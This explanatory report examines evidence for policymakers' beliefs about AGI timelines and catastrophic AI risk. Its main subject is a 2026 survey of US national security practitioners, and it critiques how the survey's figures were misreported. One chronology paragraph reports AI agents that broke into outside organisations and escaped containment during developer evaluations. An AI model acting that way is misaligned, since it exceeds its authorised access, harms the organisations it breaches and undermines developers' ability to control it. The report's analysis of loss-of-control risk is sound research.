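# What Policymakers Believe About AGI Timelines and Catastrophic AI Risk: The Evidence

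## What counts as evidence of an official's belief

Policymakers' beliefs about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are the expectations that legislators, defence and intelligence officials, diplomats and heads of government hold about when AI systems will match or surpass people at most kinds of mental work, and whether such systems could escape control or kill on a vast scale. They fund military AI programmes, write the rules for the companies that build AI and negotiate with rival states, so their expectations matter even when they are wrong. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1976 that many conflicts arise from how leaders perceive a situation rather than from the situation itself. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) extend the point to AI in *AI and the Future of National Security*, arguing that officials who overrate the technology in one field and dismiss it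 in another will rely on it too much in the first and prepare too little in the second.

AI researchers have answered large surveys about the future of their field for years, but far fewer officials have been asked such questions. When the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, began the project behind its 2026 survey, it described the empirical research on how national security officials see AGI as "limited" (*IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project*, 2025). Part of the reason is that these officials are hard to survey. In IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, a speaker from the Forecasting Research Institute, which worked on the survey, called them "very difficult to reach". Most of the evidence is therefore indirect and comes from speeches, hearing transcripts, remembered conversations,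 budgets and laws.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, but there is no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight. The researchers work at RAND, a US policy research organisation, and had language models draft most of the text, which they then checked and revised. One definition is AI that does "most economically valuable work" at human level. A stricter one is AI that is as good as the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Another is AI that affects society as much as the industrial revolution did, whatever its abilities.

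An official's predicted date for AGI depends heavily on which milestone the official has in mind. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They also distinguish between when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when people use it widely, and when the economy visibly changes. An intelligence official who says "AGI by 2030" and a labour minister who expects no great upheaval before 2045 may therefore hold the same view.

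Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Some people expect it soon after AGI, others much later or never.

Loss of control has a fairly standard definition, though not a universal one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts that the British government published, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". An AI need not rebel for this to happen. The report's glossary includes "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that their own control weakens, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also covers both people ceding control and AI undermining it.

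The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a lower bar for loss of control. As quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), loss of control occurs when humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", even if they could regain it. The term is looser still in China. Tsinghua CISS (2025), in its *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)*, found no established definition of it for AI in Chinese writing. The everyday Chinese word covers anything that stops working according to set rules or human wishes, which would include an ordinary malfunction.

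Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm, and the threshold differs by source. Extinction risk is the much narrower chance that AI ends the human species. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about both a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050 and extinction within the next 50 years. The two questions differ in time window as well as death toll, so readers can't simply subtract one answer from the other.

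An official's view of when AGI will arrive does not determine their view of catastrophic risk. A defence official might expect AGI by 2030 and worry little about it, because she thinks engineers will keep the systems obedient and her own side will have them first. Her colleague in biosecurity might think AGI is a marketing term, yet see a high risk that a terrorist group will use an AI model no more capable than today's to help build a pathogen. His position is coherent. Bengio, Clare and colleagues class biological weapons and cyberattacks as malicious use and loss of control as a malfunction, while Sarma and colleagues argue that dangerous capabilities may well arrive before AGI under any definition. Poll questions about AGI alone would miss his concern, while questions limited to catastrophe would make her seem uninterested in advanced AI.

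### What officials believe, say and do

An official's belief is private. Observers can see only speech, which gives a stated belief, and conduct (spending, laws, plans), from which they can try to infer a revealed belief. Both are imperfect evidence of the private belief.

Officials suit their words to the audience. A minister may stress growth to investors and danger at a safety summit, and mean both. People outside politics also feel pressure about what they say. The preamble to a 2023 statement on extinction risk, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), says that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe dangers. Confidentiality only partly solves the problem. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues kept every answer confidential, but they caution that the 16 respondents who were interviewed may have given answers that sounded respectable, an effect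 known as social desirability bias.

A public warning may also hurt a legislator politically if their own president has made speed the national policy, and it may help a member of the opposition. Ministers and generals often read out sentences that their staff wrote and several departments cleared, so a line about extinction can reflect the outcome of an argument among drafters. Officials with security clearances may know things about AI systems that they cannot repeat, so outsiders cannot distinguish their silence from indifference.

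Industry lobbying makes it harder to infer officials' beliefs from their statements. Some respondents to the 2026 survey worried that officials without technical staff depend on companies' accounts of the technology. Those companies have reason to promise AGI soon, which attracts investment, and to play down its dangers, which attract regulation. An official who repeats a chief executive's forecast may believe it or may have no other forecast to repeat.

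Many officials probably have no settled view and come up with a date on the spot when asked for one. Sarma and colleagues report that among AI researchers, changing the framing while keeping the same definition can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years. Estimates from legislators who rarely think about the subject are unlikely to be more stable.

Remarks that go against the speaker's interests, such as a warning that contradicts the party line or an admission of ignorance under oath, are better evidence of belief. Remarks meant to win applause are weak evidence, whatever position they support.

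A government's actions can fit very different beliefs, though they seem more solid than talk because money and law commit a government in a way that a speech does not. Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or another attack like that of 11 September 2001 without first agreeing that it is likely. A contingency plan for AGI therefore shows only that somebody thought AGI plausible and serious enough to plan for. Sarma and colleagues add that two decision-makers who accept the same forecast can choose differently, because they face different constraints and weigh security against innovation differently. A government may race to build AI because it doubts the danger or because it thinks AI would be more dangerous in a rival's hands.

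Inaction is no easier to interpret. In their foreword to the 2026 survey, Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, describe a community that has reached a judgment about AI while the institutions around it have failed to act on it. Someone who looked only at those institutions would wrongly conclude that the people inside them were unconcerned.

### Forecasts, and why concern is not one

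To find out when someone expects AGI, forecasters ask for three dates, because a single year doesn't show how sure the respondent is. P10 is the year by which the respondent sees a 10 percent chance that AGI will have arrived, P50 the year by which the chance is 50 percent, and P90 the year by which it is 90 percent.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give the example of a person who answers 2028, 2032 and 2050 for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles (P10, P50 and P90). That person sees a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2028, a 40 percent chance between then and 2032, a 40 percent chance over the next 18 years, and a 10 percent chance that it comes after 2050 or never. A table of medians would show "2032" both for this person and for someone who answers 2031, 2032 and 2034, but the first sees a real chance of AGI within the term of a government already in office and the second sees hardly any. The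 P10 may matter more than the median to anyone who writes contingency plans.

The three dates must run in order, P10 ≤ P50 ≤ P90. Of the 111 respondents to the 2026 survey, two gave their dates in reverse order and 17 more gave dates in no consistent order. The researchers reversed the two and, for the 17, kept only the middle date. To produce one curve for the whole group, they fitted a lopsided bell curve to each remaining set of three dates, picked respondents at random, drew a year from each one's curve and redrew any year before 2026. The medians come directly from respondents' answers, but the group curve depends partly on the assumed shape, as the researchers acknowledge, so it deserves less trust.

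A statement of concern doesn't specify which harm an official has in mind or how likely they think it is. Bengio, Clare and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, and they cover eight kinds, from criminal use of AI-generated content to job losses to loss of control. An official who is "very concerned about AI risk" might have any of the eight in mind. Even if two officials both mean mass death, one may put the chance at 1 percent and the other at 50, and both can truthfully say they are very concerned. Rankings don't show how large an official thinks a risk is either, because someone who thinks every AI threat is negligible can still name the largest.

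### What to ask of a source

Five questions apply to every survey, transcript and budget line that bears on officials' beliefs.

- Who answered or spoke? A serving minister, a retired general, a legislator's aide and an academic adviser are different witnesses, and the word "policymakers" often covers all of them. The group changes the result. When the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time, the median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of prediction) and 2037 for the public.
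- How did they come to be in the record? A convenience sample consists of people whom the researchers could reach. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited through professional networks and say that their sample probably has too many people who already regard AI as an important policy issue. Parliamentary debates have the same flaw, because members who do not care about AI rarely turn up to speak on it.
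- What were the exact words? "All domains" sets a higher bar than "most tasks", and a translated "loss of control" may not be the same claim at all.
- Who paid, and who published? The Future of Life Institute supported the 2026 survey. It campaigns on AI risk, and it also hosts a statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. That does not make the figures wrong, and IST says its authors alone answer for the analysis. It does bear on which questions they asked and which answers went into the headline.
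- When, relative to events? Opinion collected the week before a shock and the week after it should not go into one average without a warning. The Forecasting Research Institute launched its survey on 20 April 2026, and on 8 May METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, added a much-discussed new model to the benchmark that some of the questions were about.

### A short chronology, 2023 to 2026

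On 30 May 2023, several hundred scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and one former head of state, Kersti Kaljulaid of Estonia. The statement contains no date or probability, so someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could have signed it sincerely.

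In November 2023 the British government held the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China and the European Union were among those who endorsed a declaration that AI could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. After that, officials who spoke of extreme risk could cite an agreed diplomatic text, so their statements were safer to make and are slightly weaker evidence of what they believe.

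The tone in Washington changed in 2025. President Trump signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI on 23 January, and an AI Action Plan followed on 23 July. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues read the administration's orders as putting adoption ahead of new restrictions. By January 2026, the Pentagon's AI strategy stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The strategy doesn't estimate the likelihood of either risk, so its drafters may have thought misaligned AI unlikely, or likely but still preferable to moving too slowly.

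On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had broken into real organisations during evaluations, and WIRED reported in August that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had also escaped containment. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for a briefing, state attorneys general told it to preserve its records, and more cases came to light in September. Whether these incidents were "loss of control" depends on the definition. The agents plainly exceeded what their developers had authorised, which may satisfy the European wording, but the developers regained control, so the incidents don't meet the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

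The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) closed its survey on 15 July. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, its press release for the results, a speaker says the incidents "all happened after the survey closed". They were reported after that date but happened earlier. OpenAI's technical report, published in August 2026, dates the Hugging Face attack to 11–13 July, and Anadolu Agency reported that the Anthropic breaches went back to April. Respondents could not have known about the incidents when they answered, unless they had heard through their jobs.

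## A 2026 survey of United States national security practitioners

Policymakers rarely give a date or a probability in speeches and hearings. IST asked people with government careers for both, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues presented the results on 2 September 2026 as the "first unclassified survey" of national security practitioners. The median respondent expected AGI-like systems around 2032, and the median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was one in three. Among respondents who estimated both the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe and the risk they would accept, 61 percent put the actual risk at or above the acceptable level.

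The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) had loss of control in mind from the start. It announced the project in October 2025, with the Future of Life Institute as partner and funder, and modeled it on the work of the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to estimate the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. IST wanted a similar estimate for AI, and it wanted to know how much risk officials would tolerate for the sake of the benefits. Its staff began writing the questionnaire three months after the announcement. The project's theme may have affected who took part, because people who think such questions are silly are less likely to spend 40 minutes answering them.

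### Who answered

The questionnaire had more than 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes. IST ran it from 30 April to 15 July 2026, after a pilot and advice from the Forecasting Research Institute. It recruited through its own professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and paid $150 to each person who finished. It sent 350 invitations and got 111 completed surveys, a response rate of 32 percent. Sixteen of the 111 answered in an interview and the rest online.

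The respondents were senior. About 97 of them (87 percent) had served in the US government, for a median of ten years, and nearly a quarter of those had served for 20 years or more. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list former under secretaries, retired lieutenant generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council among them. Of those with government service, 47 percent had worked in the Defense Department, 36 percent in the State Department, 33 percent in the Executive Office of the President, 21 percent in the intelligence agencies and 17 percent in or for Congress. The congressional group is about 16 people and includes staff and support agencies, so it may contain no elected politicians.

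None of the published answers about AGI or catastrophe are broken down by agency, and IST does not separate serving officials from former ones. A breakdown by agency would be unreliable anyway, because the intelligence group has only about 20 people and the FBI group about six. The groups also overlap. The agency percentages add up to nearly 200, so the average respondent with government service had worked at about two agencies. Someone may yet publish a comparison, since IST has offered the data to outside researchers and, by late October, had gathered people from industry, government and research to go through the results (Verman and Karlen, 2026, *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security*).

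The respondents' involvement with AI matters more for the results than their seniority. Ninety-three percent had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 percent worked on AI's risks and opportunities as part of their job. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count this as a strength, and for some questions it is, because these are the people who would write a threat assessment about AI. But the respondents' views are a poor guide to what a typical colonel or ambassador thinks. In their foreword, Shanahan and Reiner write that the sample size was "designed to ensure our audience was not overly biased in either direction". A larger sample can't ensure that. If IST had recruited more people through the same networks, it would have measured the same tilt more precisely.

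### AGI by 2032, for most

The survey defined AGI-like systems as future AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence "in all domains", and ASI-like systems as AI that significantly surpasses humans in all domains. These definitions don't mention cost or require that anyone use the systems.

Respondents' median best guess for when AGI will arrive was 2032. Sixty-three percent of respondents gave a best guess of 2032 or earlier, and 80 percent gave 2035 or earlier. Each best guess is a P50, so someone who answered "2032" still sees an even chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of that year.

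The best guesses include those of the 17 people whose three dates ran in no consistent order. If all 111 respondents gave a date, about 70 of them said 2032 or earlier, so removing the 17 would leave the median at 2032 even if theirs were the earliest answers. If theirs were late answers, removing them could bring the median forward by an unknown amount. The inconsistent answers are a bigger problem for the median "90 percent" date of 2040, which the Institute for Security and Technology put in its press release, because that figure can be based on at most 94 people. Counting two more who gave their dates in reverse, one in six respondents had trouble with a standard forecasting format, so many of these dates probably came from people who do not often think in probabilities.

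The superintelligence result is harder to interpret. The median year for the move from AGI to ASI was 2038, and the median gap between the two was five years. (The median years for AGI and ASI are six years apart. The two figures differ because the median of individual gaps need not equal the gap between the medians.) Twenty respondents said the transition would never happen. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also report that 81 percent expect it within ten years of AGI, but they don't state whether that figure includes the twenty. If it does, and all 111 respondents answered, then 90 expect the transition within ten years, 20 expect none, and one gave some other answer. It seems more likely that the 81 percent excludes the twenty, in which case it represents about 74 people, two-thirds of the sample. The 2038 median may exclude them too, which would make it the median among only those who think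 ASI will come.

Some respondents rejected the premise of the questions. One wrote that AGI and ASI are not "useful constructs to inform policy". Another thought the military could improve its capabilities without judging whether AGI is likely, and several suspected companies of bending the definitions to attract investment. IST calls them a "vocal minority" but doesn't report how many there were or how they answered the date questions. All open-input questions were optional, so these respondents may have skipped the dates, and the median would then describe only people who accept the premise. Other respondents thought a breakthrough to AGI was inevitable and that ASI would soon follow.

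### A one-in-three chance of losing control

The answers on loss of control were much more scattered than the dates. The median probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, and 87 percent of respondents put the probability at 10 percent or higher. But answers clustered towards the two ends, with a quarter of respondents giving 15 percent or less and another quarter giving 75 percent or more. Fairly few gave answers near the median. One group thought loss of control unlikely and another thought it probable, so the median might mislead a policymaker into thinking that most respondents were moderately worried.

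The wording of the question may explain some of the split. The Institute for Security and Technology's report describes the question as being about AI operating "outside human control", while its press release adds "with no way to regain it". The report does not include the questionnaire, so it is unclear which wording respondents saw. The wording determines whether an incident like the Hugging Face break-in would count.

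Thirty-nine percent of respondents ranked people gradually ceding agency to AI among their top three threats, and several wrote about oversight weakening as staff lose skills and forget what they have handed over. Seventy-two percent named deliberate misuse of AI by adversaries, for instance to make biological or cyber weapons.

Answers to the catastrophe questions show that most respondents don't equate loss of control with mass death. Forty percent gave at least a 5 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, including 26 percent who gave at least 10 percent. The other 60 percent gave less than 5 percent. On extinction within 50 years, most chose a figure below 1 percent. For a respondent who puts loss of control at 33 percent and catastrophe at just under 5 percent, at most about one loss of control in seven would kill more than 10 million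 people, even if loss of control caused every such catastrophe. The share would be lower still because the catastrophe question covers the period to 2050 and the control question only ten years. This respondent combines answers to two questions and may match nobody exactly, but the gap between the two sets of answers is too wide to be explained by which respondents fall in the middle.

Their policy preferences fit this milder reading. When asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38 percent chose a balance, 29 percent leaned towards speed and 32 percent towards safety. Only 12 percent strongly prioritised safety. If most of the group firmly believed in a one-in-three chance of permanently losing control of AI within a decade, more of them should have done so. Perhaps they think that loss of control would be survivable, or that slowing down would let China take the lead.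 They may also not be very confident in the number. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance of doom at 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". The same article quotes specialists' estimates as high as 99.99 percent. The practitioners' 33 percent should be treated as no more precise than these estimates.

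Respondents were also divided on whether reliable warning signs would precede an AGI-like system. Thirty-nine percent were confident that they would and 39 percent were sceptical, with only 5 percent very confident. Several added that even if a sign appeared, no legal framework or agreed threshold exists to trigger a decision.

### The 61 percent

The most quoted result compares how likely each respondent thought an AI catastrophe was by 2050 with how much risk of one they thought society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Opinions on acceptable risk varied widely. Thirty-five percent would accept only a risk below 1 percent, 12 percent would accept 20 percent or more, and 24 percent were too unsure to name a limit.

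Only 56 people gave a concrete answer to both questions. Of these, 25 (45 percent) put the risk in a higher range than their limit, nine (16 percent) put it in the same range, and 22 (39 percent) put it lower. The 61 percent figure combines the first two groups, but including the nine is debatable. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the limit in one place as the maximum risk that society should accept, which makes a risk equal to the limit acceptable. In a chart caption they describe it as the level at which pursuing AI leadership becomes unacceptable, which places the nine with the 25. Because the survey offered ranges and not exact numbers, a person whose risk and limit fell in the same range could have thought the risk was above or below their limit.

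Of the 111 respondents, 34 (31 percent) judged the risk to be at or above their limit. The other 55 might have gone either way, so the share for the full sample lies between 31 and 80 percent. Leaving them out is reasonable, because a risk can't be compared with a limit that a person declined to name. But Shanahan and Reiner refer in the foreword to a "majority of respondents", and a heading in the appendix has "most experts" placing the risk above their threshold. Even among the 56 people whose answers could be compared, only 45 percent placed it above.

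The survey still supports a more modest finding. Among the national security professionals who were willing to give numbers for both the risk from AI and their own limit, 25 thought AI was on course to exceed that limit, 22 thought it would stay within it, and nine gave answers too close to call.

### What the silent two-thirds could change

IST did not claim that its sample was representative. We can work out how much this matters, at least for the 239 people who were invited but did not complete the survey.

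If all 111 respondents answered the question about AGI dates, the 63 percent who expect AGI by 2032 are 70 people. The share among all 350 people invited would then be 20 percent (70/350) if none of the 239 who did not respond expects AGI by 2032, and 88 percent ((70 + 239)/350) if all of them do. In general, if k of the n respondents hold a view and IST invited N people, the share among those invited lies between k/N and (k + N − n)/N. The same calculation gives these ranges for other results, again assuming that all 111 answered.

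| View | Share of respondents | Possible share of all 350 invited |
|---|---|---|
| AGI-like systems by 2032 | 63% | 20% to 88% |
| AGI-like systems by 2035 | 80% | 25% to 94% |
| At least a 10% chance of AI outside human control within ten years | 87% | 28% to 96% |
| At least a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2050 | 40% | 13% to 81% |
| At least a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2050 | 26% | 8% to 77% |

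The method puts no limits on the 33 percent median. More than half of the 350 people didn't answer, so in principle their answers could have moved the median to 0 or 100 percent.

The ends of these ranges are implausibly extreme, but they show how much the results depend on assuming that non-respondents think like respondents. For a random sample of 111, the margin of error on the 63 percent would be about 9 points. The range from non-response alone is nearly four times as wide.

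Most of the 350 people invited expect AGI by 2032 if at least 106 of the 239 who did not respond, or 44 percent, share that view. If non-respondents are only half as likely as respondents to expect AGI by then, the overall figure drops to about 41 percent. A gap that large is quite plausible, because people who care about AI are more likely to answer a long survey about it and probably also expect more from it. The bias could run the other way if the officials too busy to respond are those closest to the most advanced systems, though that seems less likely to me. These calculations apply only to the 350 people IST chose to invite, and not to the thousands of officials it did not.

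### Are the dates close to the forecasters' dates?

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that the practitioners' timelines "sit close to the professional forecasting community's predictions". They cite a model by the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AGI forecasts, and a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus about the first "weakly general" AI. Judging by its name, "weakly general" AI is a lower bar than human-level ability in all domains.

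Another comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, two of whose staff co-wrote the IST report. It asked its own panel of experts about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026, overlapping with the IST survey. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

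That is 18 years later than the IST median, and the condition makes the gap look smaller than it is. Multiplying the experts' 80 percent by their conditional figures gives roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. Without the condition, AGI becomes as likely as not sometime in the late 2050s, though this is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions. The median IST respondent puts the chance of AGI by around 2040 at 90 percent, compared with about 20 percent for the median expert on the panel.

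Part of the difference comes from the definitions. The panel's AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It must also be on sale, and the question asks when most panel members will agree that it exists, which could be some time after it does. Changes of framing alone can move AI researchers' dates by 10 to 15 years, so the definition might explain most of an 18-year gap, though it is less clear that it explains all of it. "Human-level in all domains" is also demanding if respondents took it literally. The simplest test would have been to ask the 111 respondents the panel's question.

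The practitioners' answers are therefore close to the forecasts that IST picked, but not to those of the panel that its own partner ran. IST interprets the overlap as a sign that AI's progress is now large enough for different groups to see it. A simpler explanation is that people who work on AI policy read the same published forecasts, and some respondents may have been repeating them.

The practitioners aren't necessarily wrong where they differ from the experts, who may be underestimating how fast AI is advancing. In the same survey, the median expert on the panel predicted that the best AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

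There is no good comparison for the IST group's answers on catastrophe. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries to rate 24 kinds of risk, and the experts judged 18 of them more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic outcomes if nothing changes, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). These experts look far more alarmed than the IST group, only a quarter of whom gave 10 percent or more. But the MIT study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, and a few very bad cyberattacks could cause that loss without killing anybody. The study also covered only 2025 to 2030, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026).

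### How the numbers changed in retelling

Most people will learn about this survey from a press release or a headline, and several of its numbers are misreported there. The worst error concerns loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) wrote in its press release that "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years", and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues repeat the sentence on the report's web page. The 33 percent is the median probability that respondents gave, not the share who expect the event. The published figures show only that between a quarter and a half of respondents think loss of control is more likely than not, since at least a quarter gave a probability of 75 percent or more and at most half gave one above 33 percent. The true share might be a third, but IST hasn't published it.

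Speakers at the launch event overstated some of the survey's findings. The Institute for Security and Technology quotes Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, as saying that respondents are "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. A moment earlier she had said that a "sizable minority" fears this, which is much closer to the data. She also described the 61 percent figure as being about loss of control, but the question covered any catastrophe caused by AI, including deliberate use by a terrorist. Another speaker said that 70 percent of the biological and chemical weapons group thought AI already raises the risk of bioweapons development, and that 33 percent expected it to within two to three years. In the report, 33 percent think it already does and another 37 percent expect it to within two to three years, for a total of 70 percent. Only 25 people answered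 that section.

Some coverage also presented subgroup results as results for the whole sample. Forty-two people answered the cybersecurity section, and 93 percent of them favoured some form of regulatory standard. The press release described this as support for "mandatory regulations", although they split three ways on the kind of standard and only 26 percent chose mandatory federal rules across all sectors. A Russian news article, *85% экспертов по нацбезопасности требуют надзора за ИИ до развёртывания моделей* (2026), then gave the 93 percent as a share of all 111 respondents. Its title, which translates as "85% of national security experts demand AI oversight before models are deployed", also uses a figure from the cybersecurity section, where 85 percent is about 36 people, a third of the sample.

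Other journalists were more careful. Cybersecurity Dive reported on weak government testing and dependence on industry, and left out the AGI dates and the 33 percent. The headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, is accurate. If all 111 respondents answered the question, about 97 gave loss of control at least a 10 percent chance. At most 14 of them had never served in government, so at least 83 were current or former officials. The headline also does not generalize to officials whom IST did not reach.

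## Polls of legislators and other public officials

No published poll appears to have asked the members of any legislature when they expect AGI, or how likely they think loss of control or human extinction is. The Institute for Security and Technology put such questions to people with government careers, but only about 16 of them had worked in or for Congress. Since 2022 other pollsters have surveyed British MPs, congressional staff, American local officials and defence technology chiefs on AI, asking about optimism, jobs, regulation and adoption. The results show how uneasy officials felt and how little many of them thought they knew, but nobody can derive a date for AGI or a probability of catastrophe from them.

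### Unease about AI in general

YouGov polled 108 British MPs online between 3 and 31 May 2023 for Appraise, a network of people who work in AI policy and advocacy. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44 percent felt optimistic about AI and 23 percent felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?* adds that 27 percent were more pessimistic than optimistic and 29 percent were unsure. Nine percent thought that AI's impact would be fairly shared across society, and 6 percent thought that existing regulators had the skills to deal with it.

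MPs' comfort with AI depended on the use. Fifty-seven percent were comfortable with software that filters out spam and fraudulent email, compared with 30 percent for AI that decides which harmful content to remove. Two-thirds were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content. All of these uses existed in 2023. YouGov also asked about the speed of AI development, which is closer to the subject of AGI, but an MP might think AI is moving too fast for unrelated reasons, such as cheating in schools.

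The poll's timing also limits its usefulness. Scientists and executives published their statement on extinction risk on 30 May, the day before the poll closed, so most of the MPs polled had probably already answered. Voters elected a new House of Commons in July 2024.

A larger and better-designed survey covers officials with much less power over AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of two random samples of elected officials from US counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. CivicPulse, a non-profit that specialises in such surveys, collected 524 responses in May and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 504 responses to the same questions from different officials a year later.

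Most questions concerned the effects of AI between 2025 and 2050. Across the two survey years, 83 percent of respondents expected more surveillance, 69 percent more misinformation and 53 percent a weaker US democracy, while 62 percent expected more innovation. The item closest to a catastrophe was war between great powers, which 56 percent thought AI would make more likely; 24 percent had no opinion. Hatz and colleagues reported no questions about AGI, loss of control or extinction.

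Hatz and colleagues asked officials whether AI's overall impact up to 2100 would be positive or negative. In 2022, 37 percent said positive and 35 percent negative. In 2023, only 22 percent said positive and 55 percent negative. This is the largest swing towards pessimism in any of the polls, but the answers don't show which harms the officials had in mind. The question also served as the outcome measure for an experiment within the survey, so some answers may partly reflect the experimental treatment. Despite the swing, Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change between the two years in officials' views on the specific effects of AI, from jobs to war.

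Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall, from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans, and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. The two parties gave similar answers to most questions about AI's harms and benefits, but they differed much more on what government should do. This makes it harder to infer beliefs from votes, because a Republican who opposes an AI bill may expect the same harms as the Democrat who wrote it but distrust regulation as a remedy.

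Just over half of the local officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57 percent thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. Hatz and colleagues point out that most policymakers have no training in forecasting, and warn that the results may not apply to state or federal policymakers. They knew of only one earlier study of US policymakers' opinions on AI, a survey of 690 local officials about the adoption of technologies such as self-driving cars and autonomous surgery. None of these surveys included members of the European Parliament or US state legislators, who have written much of the country's AI law.

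### How far 108 MPs can speak for 650

Small legislatures make for small polls. For a random sample, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1)),

where p is the share who gave an answer, n the number of respondents and N the size of the chamber. The last term corrects for the fact that the sample is a sizeable part of the whole. If 100 of 650 MPs respond and half of them agree with a statement, the margin is 9.8 points before the correction and 9.0 after it.

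In the YouGov poll of 108 MPs, 44 percent were optimistic, but with sampling error the share in the whole House could be anywhere from 35 to 53 percent. Optimists led pessimists by 17 points, with a margin of error of about 14 points, so they probably outnumber pessimists in the House, though the lead could be as small as 3 points or as large as 31. The 6 percent who trusted regulators' skills were six or seven MPs.

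Differences between parties are even less certain. Labour held about 30 percent of the seats at the time, so a sample that mirrored the House would have had about 32 Labour MPs and 58 Conservatives. A gap between the two groups would have to be about 20 points before a reader could be confident it was real.

The table applies the same formula to four chambers, assuming an even split of opinion. Roughly one in six MPs answered YouGov.

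| Chamber | Members | Margin if one in six answers | Answers needed for a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate | 100 | ±22 points | 80 |
| US House of Representatives | 435 | ±11 points | 205 |
| UK House of Commons | 650 | ±9 points | 242 |
| European Parliament | 720 | ±8 points | 251 |

A pollster would need responses from 80 of the 100 U.S. senators to get the precision that newspapers expect from an ordinary opinion poll. That many senators are unlikely to take part in a poll on a subject as awkward as catastrophic AI risk.

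The formula also assumes that the respondents are a random sample, which is seldom true in polls of politicians. Pollsters can match a small panel to the chamber by party, sex or region, but this doesn't remove self-selection, which also affects the IST survey. Without any assumption about the 542 MPs outside the sample, the 44 percent result is consistent with a true share of anywhere from 7 to 91 percent of the House.

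### Staff who answer for their members

In Washington, pollsters mostly question congressional staff. The firm LSG runs The Canvass, a regular Punchbowl News survey of chiefs of staff, legislative directors, press secretaries and other senior aides. In September 2023 it asked how important it was "to the member of Congress you work for" that Congress prioritise legislation on the potential risks of AI development. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass 2023* (2023) reports that 63 percent answered important and 14 percent unimportant. Among Democratic aides 71 percent chose important, compared with 55 percent of Republican aides.

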